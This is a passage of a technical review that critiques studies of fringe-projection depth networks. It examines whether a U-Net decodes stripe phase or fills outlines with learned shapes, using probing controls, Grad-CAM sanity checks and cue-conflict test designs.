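The error fell after absolute phase stopped being informative, so the original network probably did not gain much from it. It is less clear what the network used instead. Haroon and colleagues say the extra images teach "phase-invariant depth extraction", which could describe two opposite outcomes. The network may have learned to use phase differences, which is physically correct. Or it may have learned that the position of the stripes never affects the answer and concentrated on outlines and shading, since showing a network the same object under many irrelevant variations is the standard way to make it ignore those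 variations. Longer training could also explain the lower error, because 18 times as many images means 18 times as many updates in each pass through the data.

Comparing the two stripe orientations gives a rough check on whether the network relies on stripe movement. The virtual projector sits 0.1 m below the camera and 0.125 m to its left, so a change in depth shifts vertical stripes 1.25 times as far as horizontal ones, provided the stripes are equally wide. If the error came mainly from misjudging how far the stripes had moved, vertical stripes should reduce it by about 20%, to 10.3 mm. The actual reduction was 4%. With only five test objects, this is weak evidence that the network uses cues that don't depend on the stripes.

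Mixing the orientations gave 15.33 mm, and adding the code patterns and the plain images gave 20.32 mm. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, since horizontal and vertical stripes encode the same surface in different ways. The test set for their all-image experiment could also provide a direct measurement of the shape prior, because it included 30 plain white images and 30 black ones. A white image shows an evenly lit object with an outline and shading but no pattern, so any relief that a network recovers from it must come from those cues. A black image should contain even less information. However, Haroon and colleagues report only the average over all 52 kinds of image.

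That average still allows a rough estimate. Suppose the network trained on everything did no better on striped images than the one trained on striped images alone, with its 15.33 mm. Then the 16 remaining images in each set had an average error of at most

(52 × 20.32 − 36 × 15.33)/16 = 31.5 mm.

Fourteen of those 16 are code patterns, whose light and dark bands carry some depth information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. But the network evidently kept much of its accuracy on patterns that contain no smooth phase. The errors on the white images alone would show how much it keeps with no pattern.

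### Losses

The remaining changes have smaller effects. The U-Net with a 16.20 mm object error was trained on the root-mean-square error over all pixels. Training on absolute error instead raised the object error to 19.34 mm, even though absolute error is also used to score the result. The loss covers the whole image, which is mostly background, and this network predicted the background almost perfectly but the object less accurately. As a result, it had the lowest error over all pixels in the comparison, 2.03 mm.

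Computing the loss on object pixels alone, the obvious remedy, failed. The squared-error version gave an object error of 18.83 mm and an average background error of 135.67 mm. Lakshman and colleagues compare this to blacking out the stripes and argue that both remove the spatial context. The comparison is weak, because the masked loss leaves the background stripes in the input, where the network can still use them. The masked loss removes any need to separate the object from its surroundings. The relief also got worse, which may mean that learning outlines helps with learning relief, as one would expect of a network that relies on outlines, although a less stable training run could have the same effect.

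A hybrid loss worked best, with 70% of the weight on the absolute error over the object and 30% on the absolute error over the whole image. It gave an error of 14.54 mm, the baseline for all the later work on this network. A squared-error version with the same weights gave 14.55 mm. All these settings were compared on the 30 test views rather than on the 30 validation views, so 14.54 mm probably understates the error a little. The paper's tables also include a lower error. The loss and architecture comparisons went back to one image per view, and the paper doesn't report combining the hybrid loss with the 18-image training set.

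### Architectures, and surfaces that only look right

After choosing the loss function, Haroon and colleagues compared four designs. TransUNet gives the clearest comparison with the U-Net because it keeps the two halves and direct links and changes only the coarse middle. There it divides the feature grid into 100 patches and applies self-attention, which lets information from each patch influence every other. This change raises the number of parameters from 31 million to 116 million and the error from 14.54 to 18.81 mm. ResUNet, which adds shortcut connections within its blocks, had an error of 23.32 mm. Lakshman and colleagues also tested Hformer, which combines convolutions and attention, and found an error of 22.17 mm.

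The networks' ranking by error changes from object to object. On the bottle view shown in the paper, TransUNet's error was 15.85 mm and the U-Net's was 21.65 mm.

Pix2Pix had the highest average error, 27.73 mm, though its depth maps look convincing. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces depth maps while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training rewards the first for output that passes as real. A smooth patch of bottle 30 mm too far back looks as real as one in the right place. Training also penalizes absolute error, which should discourage such displacements, but Haroon and colleagues still found smooth offsets of 20 to 40 mm that are hard to see in a picture of the depth map.

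The depth range Pix2Pix produced for the bottle, 1561.1 to 1776.7 mm, matches the true range exactly. The scoring procedure explains this more simply than their interpretation that Pix2Pix had learned the right statistics. Those two numbers are the stored D_min and D_max, and any output that runs from 0 to 1 gets them when the procedure converts it back to millimetres, even if everything in between is wrong.

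The size of the offsets is more informative. A network that followed the phase but picked the wrong stripe would be off by a whole period, which is 50 to 100 mm in this set-up. Offsets of 20 to 40 mm fall between the depths consistent with the stripes. A misjudged depth range could produce some of them, because every point in the rescaled target depends on that range. But a network that closely followed the phase would not displace large smooth areas by a fraction of a period. The offsets look much more like the result of fitting a plausible surface into an outline. Adversarial training may not be the main cause, since the average error on the bottle was 39.27 mm for Pix2Pix and 40.73 mm for ResUNet, which has no adversary.

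### More data and larger networks

Haroon and colleagues conclude from these tables that the networks have reached a limit. The best and worst architectures differ by a factor of only 1.9, and all are far from the sub-millimetre accuracy of the classical method. They infer that the obstacle must be missing information that "no amount of architectural engineering" can supply.

A factor of 1.9 is not obviously small, and it may not be a limit, because the group has wrongly inferred one before. In the shorter version of their paper, Lakshman and colleagues reported a root-mean-square error of 60.26 mm for a U-Net trained on 240 views with one striped image each. The errors of Pix2Pix and Hformer were within 1.4 mm of that, and the group concluded that a single fringe image lacks the information for anything better. With a different loss, optimiser and training schedule, the U-Net's error is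 now 17.88 mm. The input is still one image, so the three architectures had similar errors because of a shared weakness in training rather than a limit set by the optics.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of network size. A network with 116 million parameters and 240 training images may well do worse because it overfits, as the paper suggests for some of the larger designs. Training errors would help to show whether it does, but the tables contain only test errors.

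Other groups have kept trying new architectures. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *UHRNet*, acknowledge that networks going straight from stripes to depth are less accurate than phase shifting, and try to narrow the gap with blocks that preserve high-resolution detail. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Hybrid Mamba-Transformer Network for Single-Shot 3D Reconstruction from Fringe Patterns*, attribute the problem to convolutional networks' difficulty in relating distant parts of an image, and add a component that scans the feature map in four directions. TransUNet's poor result counts somewhat against this explanation, at least for small training sets. A lower error from a new architecture would show that the old one was not at the limit, but not which cue the new one uses. *Generalized Fringe-to-Phase Framework for Single-Shot 3D Reconstruction* (2023) challenges the idea of missing information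 more directly. It reports that a network given a single greyscale image achieves higher accuracy than image-to-depth networks by outputting phase-shifted images and a coarse phase map.

The 20.6% gain from extra horizontal images contradicts the idea that the error had levelled off. The narrower claim that more data leaves the shortcut in place could still be true, because a network can lower its error by improving its template for bottles. The gain also doesn't show what more varied data would do, since the 4,320 images show the same 40 objects as the original 240. Testing that would require training networks on, say, 10, 20 and 40 objects, comparing their errors on new shapes, and repeating the diagnostic tests on each one. Haroon and colleagues ran those tests only on the U-Net trained with one image per view.

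## Looking inside the network: probes and attention maps

The diagnosis of a shortcut in the fringe U-Net rests on three tests that Haroon and colleagues ran on their best version of it, the one with the 14.54 mm error. Two of the tests examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Probing measures which quantities a small model can read from those numbers, and Grad-CAM maps the regions that most affect the output. (The third test uses an image of a flat plane.)

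### Nine layers, two targets

To probe a network, a researcher freezes it, runs images through it and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a much smaller network, the probe, to predict a chosen quantity from those activations alone. If the probe does well on held-out images, the layer contains that quantity in a form a small network can extract. The researcher repeats this with a new probe for each layer and compares the errors.

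Haroon and colleagues probed four layers in the U-Net's encoder (its shrinking half), one in the coarse middle and four in the decoder (its restoring half). The probes' targets were the correct depth map, rescaled, and an edge map made by passing that depth map through a Sobel filter, which responds to abrupt changes. Averaged over the nine layers, the mean squared error was 0.000379 for edges and 0.001069 for depth, which is 2.82 times as high. They conclude that the network represents shape more explicitly than depth, and that its decoder builds depth from shape instead of refining it from phase.

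In their follow-up, Haroon and colleagues probed a redesigned network that outputs wrapped phase, which a fixed calculation then converts to depth. The table gives both sets of errors in thousandths.

| Layer | Depth network: edges | Depth network: depth | Ratio | Phase network: edges | Phase network: depth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | 0.387 | 2.284 | 5.90 | 0.348 | 2.235 | 6.42 |
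| Encoder 2 | 0.343 | 1.765 | 5.15 | 0.345 | 1.865 | 5.41 |
| Encoder 3 | 0.336 | 1.391 | 4.14 | 0.356 | 1.703 | 4.78 |
| Encoder 4 | 0.399 | 0.888 | 2.23 | 0.390 | 1.631 | 4.18 |
| Coarse middle | 0.468 | 1.099 | 2.35 | 0.463 | 2.223 | 4.80 |
| Decoder 1 | 0.439 | 0.882 | 2.01 | 0.431 | 1.890 | 4.38 |
| Decoder 2 | 0.375 | 0.411 | 1.10 | 0.388 | 1.838 | 4.74 |
| Decoder 3 | 0.308 | 0.371 | 1.20 | 0.407 | 2.161 | 5.31 |
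| Decoder 4 | 0.355 | 0.527 | 1.48 | 0.416 | 2.244 | 5.39 |
| Average | 0.379 | 1.069 | 2.82 | 0.394 | 1.977 | 5.02 |

The phase network is supposed to avoid the shortcut, yet its depth-to-edge ratio is 5.02, compared with 2.82 for the depth network. If a high ratio indicated a shortcut, the phase network would rely on it more than the depth network it was meant to fix. The two networks' edge errors are within 4% of each other, so almost all of the difference in ratio comes from the depth errors. As expected, depth is easier to read from the network trained to output it, and this would be equally true of a depth network that used the stripes properly.

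### Why edges come out ahead

Mean squared error depends on how much the target varies. Both targets are mostly zero, since objects cover about 7% of the pixels, but the edge map has more zeros, so a probe that always output zero would have a low error on it. If the rescaled depths on the objects are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the whole depth map is about 0.022, and an error of 0.001069 leaves 5% of it unexplained. If edges take up 3% of the edge map and have a strength of 0.3, its variance is 0.0026, and an error of 0.000379 leaves 14% unexplained. Under these assumptions, depth is easier to read than edges. More generally, the ranking reverses whenever the edge maps have less than 35% (1/2.82) of the variance of the depth maps.

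*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, uses a simple correction for this. It trains the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled targets, repeats this ten times, and reports

error reduction = 1 − (probe error)/(control error).

A probe that does no better than the control scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A probe trained on shuffled targets can do little better than predict their average, so the control error is roughly the target's variance. In the example above, depth would score about 0.95 and edges about 0.86.

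The choice of targets is also a problem. A Sobel filter is a small convolution, and each probe has four convolutional layers, so a probe that could read the depth map could compute the edges from it. Probes would therefore find edges even in a network that measured depth flawlessly. Recovering depth from edges is harder, because an outline doesn't determine the surface inside it.

The edge advantage is largest in the first encoder layer, where the ratio is 5.90. Each activation there follows two 3 × 3 convolutions and so depends on a patch of only 5 × 5 pixels, far too small to recognise a drill. The ratio is more likely high because edges, unlike depth, are local. From there to the third decoder layer, the depth error falls to a sixth of its initial value while the edge error barely changes. Any network that gradually computes depth from an image would show much the same pattern, whether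 it started from stripes or outlines.

### How much the probe does by itself

Haroon and colleagues use a probe with four convolutional layers, though they call their method linear probing. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, whereas four convolutional layers, with the usual nonlinear units between them, can do much more computation. A probe that powerful may succeed by learning the task itself, in which case we can infer little from its success about how the network represents anything.

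*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang probed a language model for parts of speech, then trained the same probes on a control task that gave each distinct word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred. The control task has no grammar to find, so a probe can do well only by memorising the words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

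The choice of control also affected comparisons between layers. The language model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Comparing raw errors across the nine U-Net layers could mislead in the same way. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

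Images have no distinct words, so a fringe probe needs a different control. Pixel position is a good basis for one, because the objects were all scanned in the same set-up and a probe could learn where an object usually is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts the label. One of its controls gives every state at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For fringe images, the first control would use the same random depth map for every view, and the second would swap depths between views at each pixel. A probe that did much better on the real depths than on either control would be using information about the particular object.

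Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared. A separate test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network cannot already encode the information needed for a random task. A useful second check is to probe an untrained network. If edges are as easy to read from a U-Net with random weights as from the trained one, training does not explain why they can be read.

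### The missing phase probe

Neither paper reports probing the depth network for phase, even though the claim is that this network ignores phase. The diagnosis used only edges and depth as probe targets. The follow-up added the sine and cosine of the phase, but only for the redesigned network. Phase had the lowest error in eight of that network's nine layers. Haroon and colleagues say this "inverts" the depth network's profile, but that comparison also requires phase errors from the depth network.

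Even with those errors, easy decoding would be weak evidence that a network uses phase. The input is the first image of the sequence, which has no added shift, so its brightness is A + B cos φ and

cos φ = (I − A)/B.

Every object has the same matte finish, so A and B mostly vary smoothly, and the cosine of the phase is nearly the input image with its contrast evened out. The sine is not much harder to obtain, because a single small filter can measure the change in brightness from one row to the next, which on a smooth surface is roughly −B sin φ times the change in phase. The cosine and sine should both be readable from early layers even before training. In the first encoder layer of the phase network, their errors were 0.000306 and 0.000279, already lower than the edge error.

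Failing to decode phase would be more informative than succeeding. If a probe could not read phase from any layer near the output, the depth network would be very unlikely to be using it there. But the direct links copy detail from the encoder into every level of the decoder, so some trace of the stripes will probably be present whether or not the network uses phase.

The phase targets may also be too coarse for this purpose. They measure 30 × 30, so each cell covers 32 rows of a 960-row image. If about 31 stripes fill the image, that is roughly one whole stripe per cell. Averaging over a whole stripe nearly cancels the sine and cosine, and always guessing the mean would then give an error of around 0.0001, below the 0.0003 that the probes averaged. Taking one pixel from each cell instead would turn the stripes into a slow wave across the image. Fewer stripes in view would make the problem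 milder, but a low phase error still needs a control before it means much. (Haroon and colleagues blame the higher phase error in the coarse middle on its low resolution, which they give as 7.5 × 7.5. A grid cannot have half a cell, and their earlier description of the same backbone gives 60 × 60, which is finer than the target.)

### Grad-CAM on a depth map

Probing shows what a layer contains, but a network may never use some of it. Grad-CAM is meant to get closer to use. Selvaraju and colleagues developed it in 2017 for classifiers, to show which parts of a picture raised the score for, say, "dog". Let F_c(i, j) be the activation of feature channel c at position (i, j) in a layer with N positions, and let y be the score. Each channel gets a weight equal to its average gradient,

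w_c = (1/N) Σ ∂y/∂F_c(i, j),

and the map is

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ w_c F_c(i, j)),

where the first sum runs over positions and the second over channels. The map is bright where channels that raise the score are active.

A depth network has no class score, so Haroon and colleagues used the mean predicted depth over the whole image as y. The mean is a reasonable choice of single number, but it discards most of the relevant information. If one part of a surface moves back and another comes forward by the same amount, the mean stays the same. With the background set to zero, the mean depends heavily on how much of the image the network treats as object. The resulting maps should therefore emphasise whatever determines the object's extent, even in a network that uses the stripes to estimate relief.

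The researchers compared each map with the edge map and with a map of stripe strength, which is the local standard deviation of brightness in the input. The table gives the average correlations over the 30 test views. There are two versions for the phase network because the score can be either the mean of its phase outputs or the mean of the depth calculated from them.

| Layer | Depth network: edges | Depth network: stripes | Phase network, phase score: edges | Phase network, phase score: stripes | Phase network, depth score: edges | Phase network, depth score: stripes |
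|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 3 | 0.011 | −0.010 | 0.132 | 0.032 | 0.092 | 0.007 |
| Encoder 4 | 0.242 | 0.183 | 0.155 | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.128 |
| Coarse middle | 0.144 | 0.130 | 0.107 | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| Decoder 1 | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.038 |
| Decoder 3 | −0.007 | 0.007 | −0.053 | −0.035 | 0.111 | 0.061 |
| Decoder 4 | 0.361 | 0.261 | 0.142 | 0.262 | 0.135 | 0.129 |
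| Average | 0.136 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.068 |

For the depth network, the average correlation is 0.136 with edges and 0.107 with stripes, a ratio of 1.28. Both correlations are small, and even the larger accounts for less than 2% of the variation in a map. Haroon and colleagues note that stripes are ahead of edges at the third decoder layer and write that "the magnitude alone is not conclusive". Their table shows edges ahead in four of the six layers, not the five they report, because stripes are also very slightly ahead at the first decoder layer.

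The follow-up treats correlations below about 0.1 as noise. Applying that rule to the depth network excludes three of its six layers. Edges lead in the remaining three by 10 to 38%, so the preference for edges survives, but the difference is small and was measured on five objects.

However, the stripe map is a poor proxy for phase. Over a whole stripe, the standard deviation of the brightness is B/√2, which depends on the stripes' contrast, not their position. The background has stripes too, so the map is high across most of the image. If a network extracted the phase perfectly from the object and used nothing else, its Grad-CAM map would match the stripe map badly. Contrast also changes at an object's outline, so the stripe and edge maps overlap.

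The phase network raises the same difficulty here as it did for the probes. When it is scored on depth, as the original network was, its average ratio is 1.54, compared with 1.28 for the original, so the supposedly repaired network favours edges more. Haroon and colleagues explain that depth scores are sensitive to the object's extent, and that the edge preference comes from the calculation that converts phase to depth. This seems plausible, but a network that outputs depth directly has just as much reason to be sensitive to extent, so the explanation also weakens the case based on the original network's ratio.

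With phase as the score, the ratio drops to 1.06, and the last decoder layer correlates clearly more with the stripes than with edges. Haroon and colleagues describe that layer's correlation of 0.262 with the stripes as their cleanest sign of attention to fringes, but the original network's was already 0.261. The main change was in the correlation with edges, which fell from 0.361 to 0.142. The phase score is also an odd quantity to explain. Sines and cosines nearly cancel when averaged over many stripes, even if all the stripes shift together, so the score hardly responds to the change that moves a surface in depth.

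### Would the maps look different without training?

A heat map can look convincing and have little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it has to memorise them, and compares its maps with those from a normally trained network. A method that explains what a network has learned should give different maps in each comparison. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, gave almost the same maps after every weight had been randomised, and those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

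Grad-CAM passed both tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but Adebayo and colleagues tested it on classifiers. On one measure of image similarity, its maps also scored as high after randomisation as those of the methods that failed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the weight test with other measures. It leaves out that similarity measure, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that such scores can stay deceptively high after randomisation.

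A U-Net needs its own test because its direct links carry sharp image detail straight into the decoder. The last decoder layer had the strongest edge correlation, 0.361, but a map taken there might follow outlines even with random weights. Recomputing the correlation on an untrained U-Net would show whether it does, and would take little compute. The second test is to retrain the network with the depth maps shuffled among the images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) has already applied both tests to networks that locate objects, so neither is limited to classification.

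### Changing the activations

Better controls would show whether a layer really encodes edges or phase, and whether an attention map depends on training. But to find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change that feature and see what happens to the output.

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, looked inside three networks that reconstruct scenes from several photographs: DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. They first used probes to recover the fundamental matrix, a 3 × 3 matrix that determines, for each point in one photograph, the line in another on which the same point must lie. None of the networks was trained to output this matrix. The probes could recover it from about the 12th to 14th layers onwards in VGGT and Depth Anything 3, and from the early decoder layers in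 DUSt3R. The main probes had a hidden layer, but linear probes showed the same trends.

To find the mechanism, the researchers examined the networks' attention heads, which determine how much each patch of one image draws on each patch of another. In VGGT, many heads between roughly the 10th and 16th layers linked patches that showed the same physical point, which is the matching step of classical stereo. When the researchers zeroed the attention in the best-matching heads, the predicted camera geometry became much worse. Disabling four heads in a single VGGT layer did substantial damage, while doing the same in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. DUSt3R also depended on its matching heads, which were in earlier layers, and zeroing whole heads or attention maps made its camera positions invalid in 72% of cases.

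This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it connects an identifiable computation to the output. Bratulić and colleagues note that the disabled heads may do more than matching. The control heads were both worse at matching and in different layers, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. Disabling poor matchers in the same middle layers would separate them. When the researchers removed only the links between exactly matching patches, the damage followed the same trend but differed in size. They suggest that neighbouring patches still supplied part of the signal.

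A similar experiment on the fringe U-Net could start with a linear probe for phase, which would identify the combinations of feature channels that carry its sine and cosine. The researcher would then remove those combinations and measure how much worse the relief becomes. As a control, the researcher would remove the same number of random combinations, since any removal could raise the error just by giving the network activations unlike those from its training.

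Swapping activations disrupts a network less than erasing them. The benchmark already has suitable images, because each view comes in 18 shifted versions, including pairs that are half a stripe apart. A researcher could run both images of a pair through the network and copy the activations for the upper half of the object from one run into the other. If the network follows the phase across the surface, its depth map should then show a step of half a period, or 25 to 50 mm before rescaling. If it fills outlines, the surface should barely change. Swapping at one direct link at a time would also show the resolution at which the stripes affect the output.

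## Testing with inputs where shape and signal disagree

Another way to test whether the network uses the stripes is to change the input instead of the activations, so that the stripes and the familiar shape indicate different depths. The optics determine the correct depth, so the test doesn't require interpreting the network's internals.

### A flat plane at 1.8 metres

In their third diagnostic test, Haroon and colleagues replaced the familiar shape with a flat rectangular plane. They showed it to the fringe U-Net with valid stripes on it, 1.8 m from the camera and well inside the range of training distances. They reasoned that a network that decodes stripes should output the same depth everywhere on the plane, while one that fills outlines with familiar surfaces would have no familiar surface for this outline.

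The output had a mean of 0.088 on the rescaled 0–1 depth scale, but its values ranged from −1.19 to 4.38. On an object with the "typical" depth range of 80 mm, that would be a spread of about 446 mm. Haroon and colleagues interpret the low mean as a collapse to the background, which the training maps set to zero. Their Grad-CAM maps for the same image show that the encoder responded much more to the stripes inside the rectangle than to those around it. They conclude that the network found the region and processed its stripes, but had no template for turning them into a surface.

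The uneven output is a failure, since a flat plane shouldn't produce widely different depth values. The near-zero mean is much weaker evidence of failure because of how the researchers rescaled the depth maps. When a plane squarely faces the camera, its nearest depth (D_min) equals its farthest (D_max), so the rescaling formula gives 0/0 and the plane has no correct output. Haroon and colleagues don't discuss this consequence of their formula when they interpret the test. They expected a uniform depth reflecting the plane's distance of 1.8 m, but no value on the 0–1 scale represents 1.8 m.

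Converting the output back to millimetres multiplies it by the depth range, which is zero here, and adds D_min. The outputs −1.19, 0.088 and 4.38 therefore all become exactly 1,800 mm, and any network would get a perfect score under the benchmark's scoring rule. If the plane were tilted just enough to put one edge a millimetre farther away, the target would become a ramp from 0 to 1 with a mean of about 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues require an out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined answer, and this test doesn't have one, at least for a network trained on rescaled depth.

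Zero is also a sensible output for this image. The training maps give zero to both the nearest point of an object and the flat, striped background, and the whole plane is at its nearest depth. Straight, evenly spaced stripes were a reliable sign of background in training, so a network that used the stripes well would have been more likely to output zero than one that ignored them. A network that filled outlines might have output something else, because the plane has a clear rectangular outline and the benchmark's 50 objects include rectangular boxes.

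The grey background around the plane was also outside the training distribution, according to the follow-up by Haroon and colleagues. The U-Net had already done badly with a blacked-out background, so the unfamiliar grey one could account for some of the wild values. Some of those values may not lie on the plane, because the quoted range covers the whole prediction. The standard deviation over just the plane's pixels, measured with the usual background, would be more useful.

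Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, to machine learning. Under their version, researchers should never credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance. Inferring a shortcut also requires caution. A shape prior could explain the near-zero output for the flat plane, but so could the training labels.

### The phase network on the same plane

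Haroon and colleagues gave the same image to the redesigned network, which outputs wrapped phase. After conversion to depth, its output was nearly uniform across the plane, with a mean of 1,795 mm and a standard deviation of 6 mm. They treat the difference between this result and the depth network's as evidence that the redesign worked.

However, they also gave this network the true fringe order at every pixel, which narrows the depth to one fringe period, or 50 to 100 mm. If the network had ignored the image and output a phase of zero everywhere, its depth estimates would have been spread evenly over one period, centred on the right depth. The mean would still have been about 1,800 mm, with a standard deviation of 14 to 29 mm (the period divided by √12). The accurate mean is therefore nearly worthless as evidence about the network. The actual standard deviation of 6 mm does show that the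 network extracted phase from the stripes, but not very precisely, since 6 mm corresponds to 22 to 43 degrees of phase.

The alignment of the bands in the phase maps is weaker evidence than the low standard deviation, though Haroon and colleagues give it more weight. They argue that a network copying brightness could not have made the bright bands of the predicted cosine fall where the predicted sine crosses zero. But a fixed step in the network scales each sine and cosine so that their squares add up to one, which forces the sine to be 0 wherever the cosine reaches 1. Given the cosine, the network only has to predict the sign of the sine.

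The comparison between the networks is uneven because the phase network had a defined task and most of the information about distance, while the depth network had neither.

A fairer test would use a flat board cut to the outline of a drill, tilted so that its far end is 80 mm behind its near end, and placed in front of the usual background. The correct rescaled output would then be a ramp from 0 to 1. Tilting the board the other way would reverse the ramp but barely change the outline, because the difference in distance alters the apparent size of either end by only about 4%. A network that follows the stripes should reverse its output, while one that fills outlines should produce something drill-shaped both times.

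### Cue conflict

The tilted board is a cue-conflict test, in which two cues imply different answers and the output shows which one the network used. Geirhos and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2019 with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Most people still see a cat in a picture of a cat with elephant skin, but standard networks classified it as an elephant.

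*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. It contains 1,280 images made from 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources, using a program that transfers the visual style of one picture to another. A network's shape bias is

n_s/(n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of images it classifies by shape and n_t the number it classifies by texture. The paper criticises the images because the style transfer separates the two cues imperfectly, so that some pictures have an ambiguous shape or texture. The formula has another weakness, which is that it leaves out every image where the network gives neither answer. A network that followed shape on 60 images, texture on 20 and neither on the other 1,200 would have a shape bias of 75%.

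Both problems are easier to avoid with stripes, whose phase a researcher can change without touching anything else in the image.

### Signal sensitivity

Let W be the depth that one fringe period spans at the object. If the phase in a patch of the surface changes by Δφ, the depth of the patch should change by WΔφ/2π. The network's signal sensitivity is then

S = (change in output depth)/(WΔφ/2π).

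A network that follows the stripes exactly has S = 1, and one that ignores them has S = 0. For an estimator that weights the stripes and a prior by their reliability, S is the weight on the stripes. In the example from the beginning, this was 0.94 with sharp stripes and 0.2 with poor ones. (No one appears to have measured S for a fringe network.)

The benchmark already has the images for this test. A researcher can take the first of a view's 18 shifted versions and replace a patch of the object with the same patch from the version shifted by 60 degrees. If W is 75 mm, the middle of the 50 to 100 mm range, the patch should move by 12.5 mm. On an object 160 mm deep, the rescaled output should change by 0.078, provided the patch avoids the nearest and farthest points, which set the scale. A change of 0.07 would give S = 0.9, and a change of 0.005 would give S = 0.06. The expected movement is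 smaller than the U-Net's average error of 14.54 mm, but most of that error should be common to both outputs and cancel.

An abrupt phase jump of 60 degrees is ambiguous because a shift of 300 degrees in the opposite direction gives the same stripes, so the patch could instead have moved 62.5 mm the other way. Surrounding the patch with rings from the versions shifted by 20 and 40 degrees makes the phase rise gradually, so only the smaller movement fits a continuous surface. Repeating the measurement with several shifts and fitting a line would also be worthwhile, as would including a control patch with altered contrast but unshifted stripes. If the control changes the output as much as the shifted patch does, the network is reacting to the disturbance and not the phase.

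The same measure works for other depth signals once their slope is known. For stereo, the slope is Z²/(fb) per pixel of disparity, or 20 mm at 2 m with the focal length and spacing used earlier. For blur, *DfD-GS* (2026), which estimates depth from defocused photographs, gives about 14 mm of depth per pixel of blur radius at 0.3 m for its camera. Blur's sensitivity to depth falls with the square of distance, so a pixel would correspond to about 56 mm at 0.6 m.

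### Swapping, removing and moving

Changing a patch measures the response to a small, local change. To pit a whole surface against an outline, a researcher could put one object's stripes on another:

I = A_drill + B_drill cos φ_can.

The brightness A and contrast B come from the drill, which preserves its outline and shading, and the phase φ comes from a spray can. The 18 shifted images are enough to calculate all three quantities at each pixel. Where the can doesn't cover the drill's outline, the calibration can supply the missing phase, because Haroon and colleagues have already built a calculation that converts a depth map back into phase.

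If the output has the can's relief, the network is relying on the stripes, and if it has the drill's, the network is relying on the outline, the shading or both. Fitting the output as a weighted sum of the two surfaces would give the share of each, and a poor fit would show that the network had followed neither and had failed on an unusual image. Keeping the shading fixed matters because shading can be a strong cue. In *Cue3D* (2025), a study of systems that generate 3D models from single images, removing the shading consistently lowered performance, while changing the texture made little difference to the leading systems.

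Replacing the stripes with uniform light is simpler, and the benchmark's white images already do this. But the result is informative mainly if the network does well, because a bad depth map could mean either that the network needs the stripes or that it fails on images unlike those it was trained on. Blacking out the background had the same problem.

Moving an object from 1.5 to 2.1 m away tests whether the network measures distance. The test works only for networks trained on unscaled depth, because with rescaled depth the correct output hardly changes as the object moves. The object also looks 71% as wide at 2.1 m as at 1.5 m, and enlarging it in proportion to its distance removes this size cue. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) uses a related adjustment, the dolly zoom, which moves the camera while changing its focal length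 so that the object stays roughly the same size in the image.

If apparent size is fixed, a network that recognised outlines would give the enlarged object the same depth at every distance. A network that measured absolute phase and could determine the fringe order would track the object's depth over the full range. If it used the phase but couldn't determine the order, its estimate might follow the object for 50 to 100 mm, jump back by one period and start again. Finding this sawtooth pattern would be especially useful because it would distinguish fringe-order ambiguity from the shortcut, which an average error can't do.

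### Conflict tests of other depth models

In similar tests on models that estimate depth from ordinary photographs, flat surfaces also cause errors, but in the opposite direction. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) reports that all six models it tested, including Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro, predicted relief that wasn't there when given an optical illusion or a view with little context. For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues collected almost 3,000 scenes in which a flat surface looks three-dimensional. The illusions caused errors in leading single-image models, and also in models that use two or more views and can therefore use disparity. These are better flat-plane tests than the fringe version because the surface has a defined depth and the picture on it suggests a specific wrong one.

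Two tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, show how to control the conflict between cues. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes apparent size and height in the picture conflict with true depth. Perspective can remove the intended conflict, so the researchers measure both cues in the finished image and adjust the scene until the conflict is present. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) varies object size gradually, from a farther object that looks smaller to one that looks much larger, and calculates how strongly the model's answers depend on size. Neither study tests a network that outputs a depth map, but both methods would work on one.

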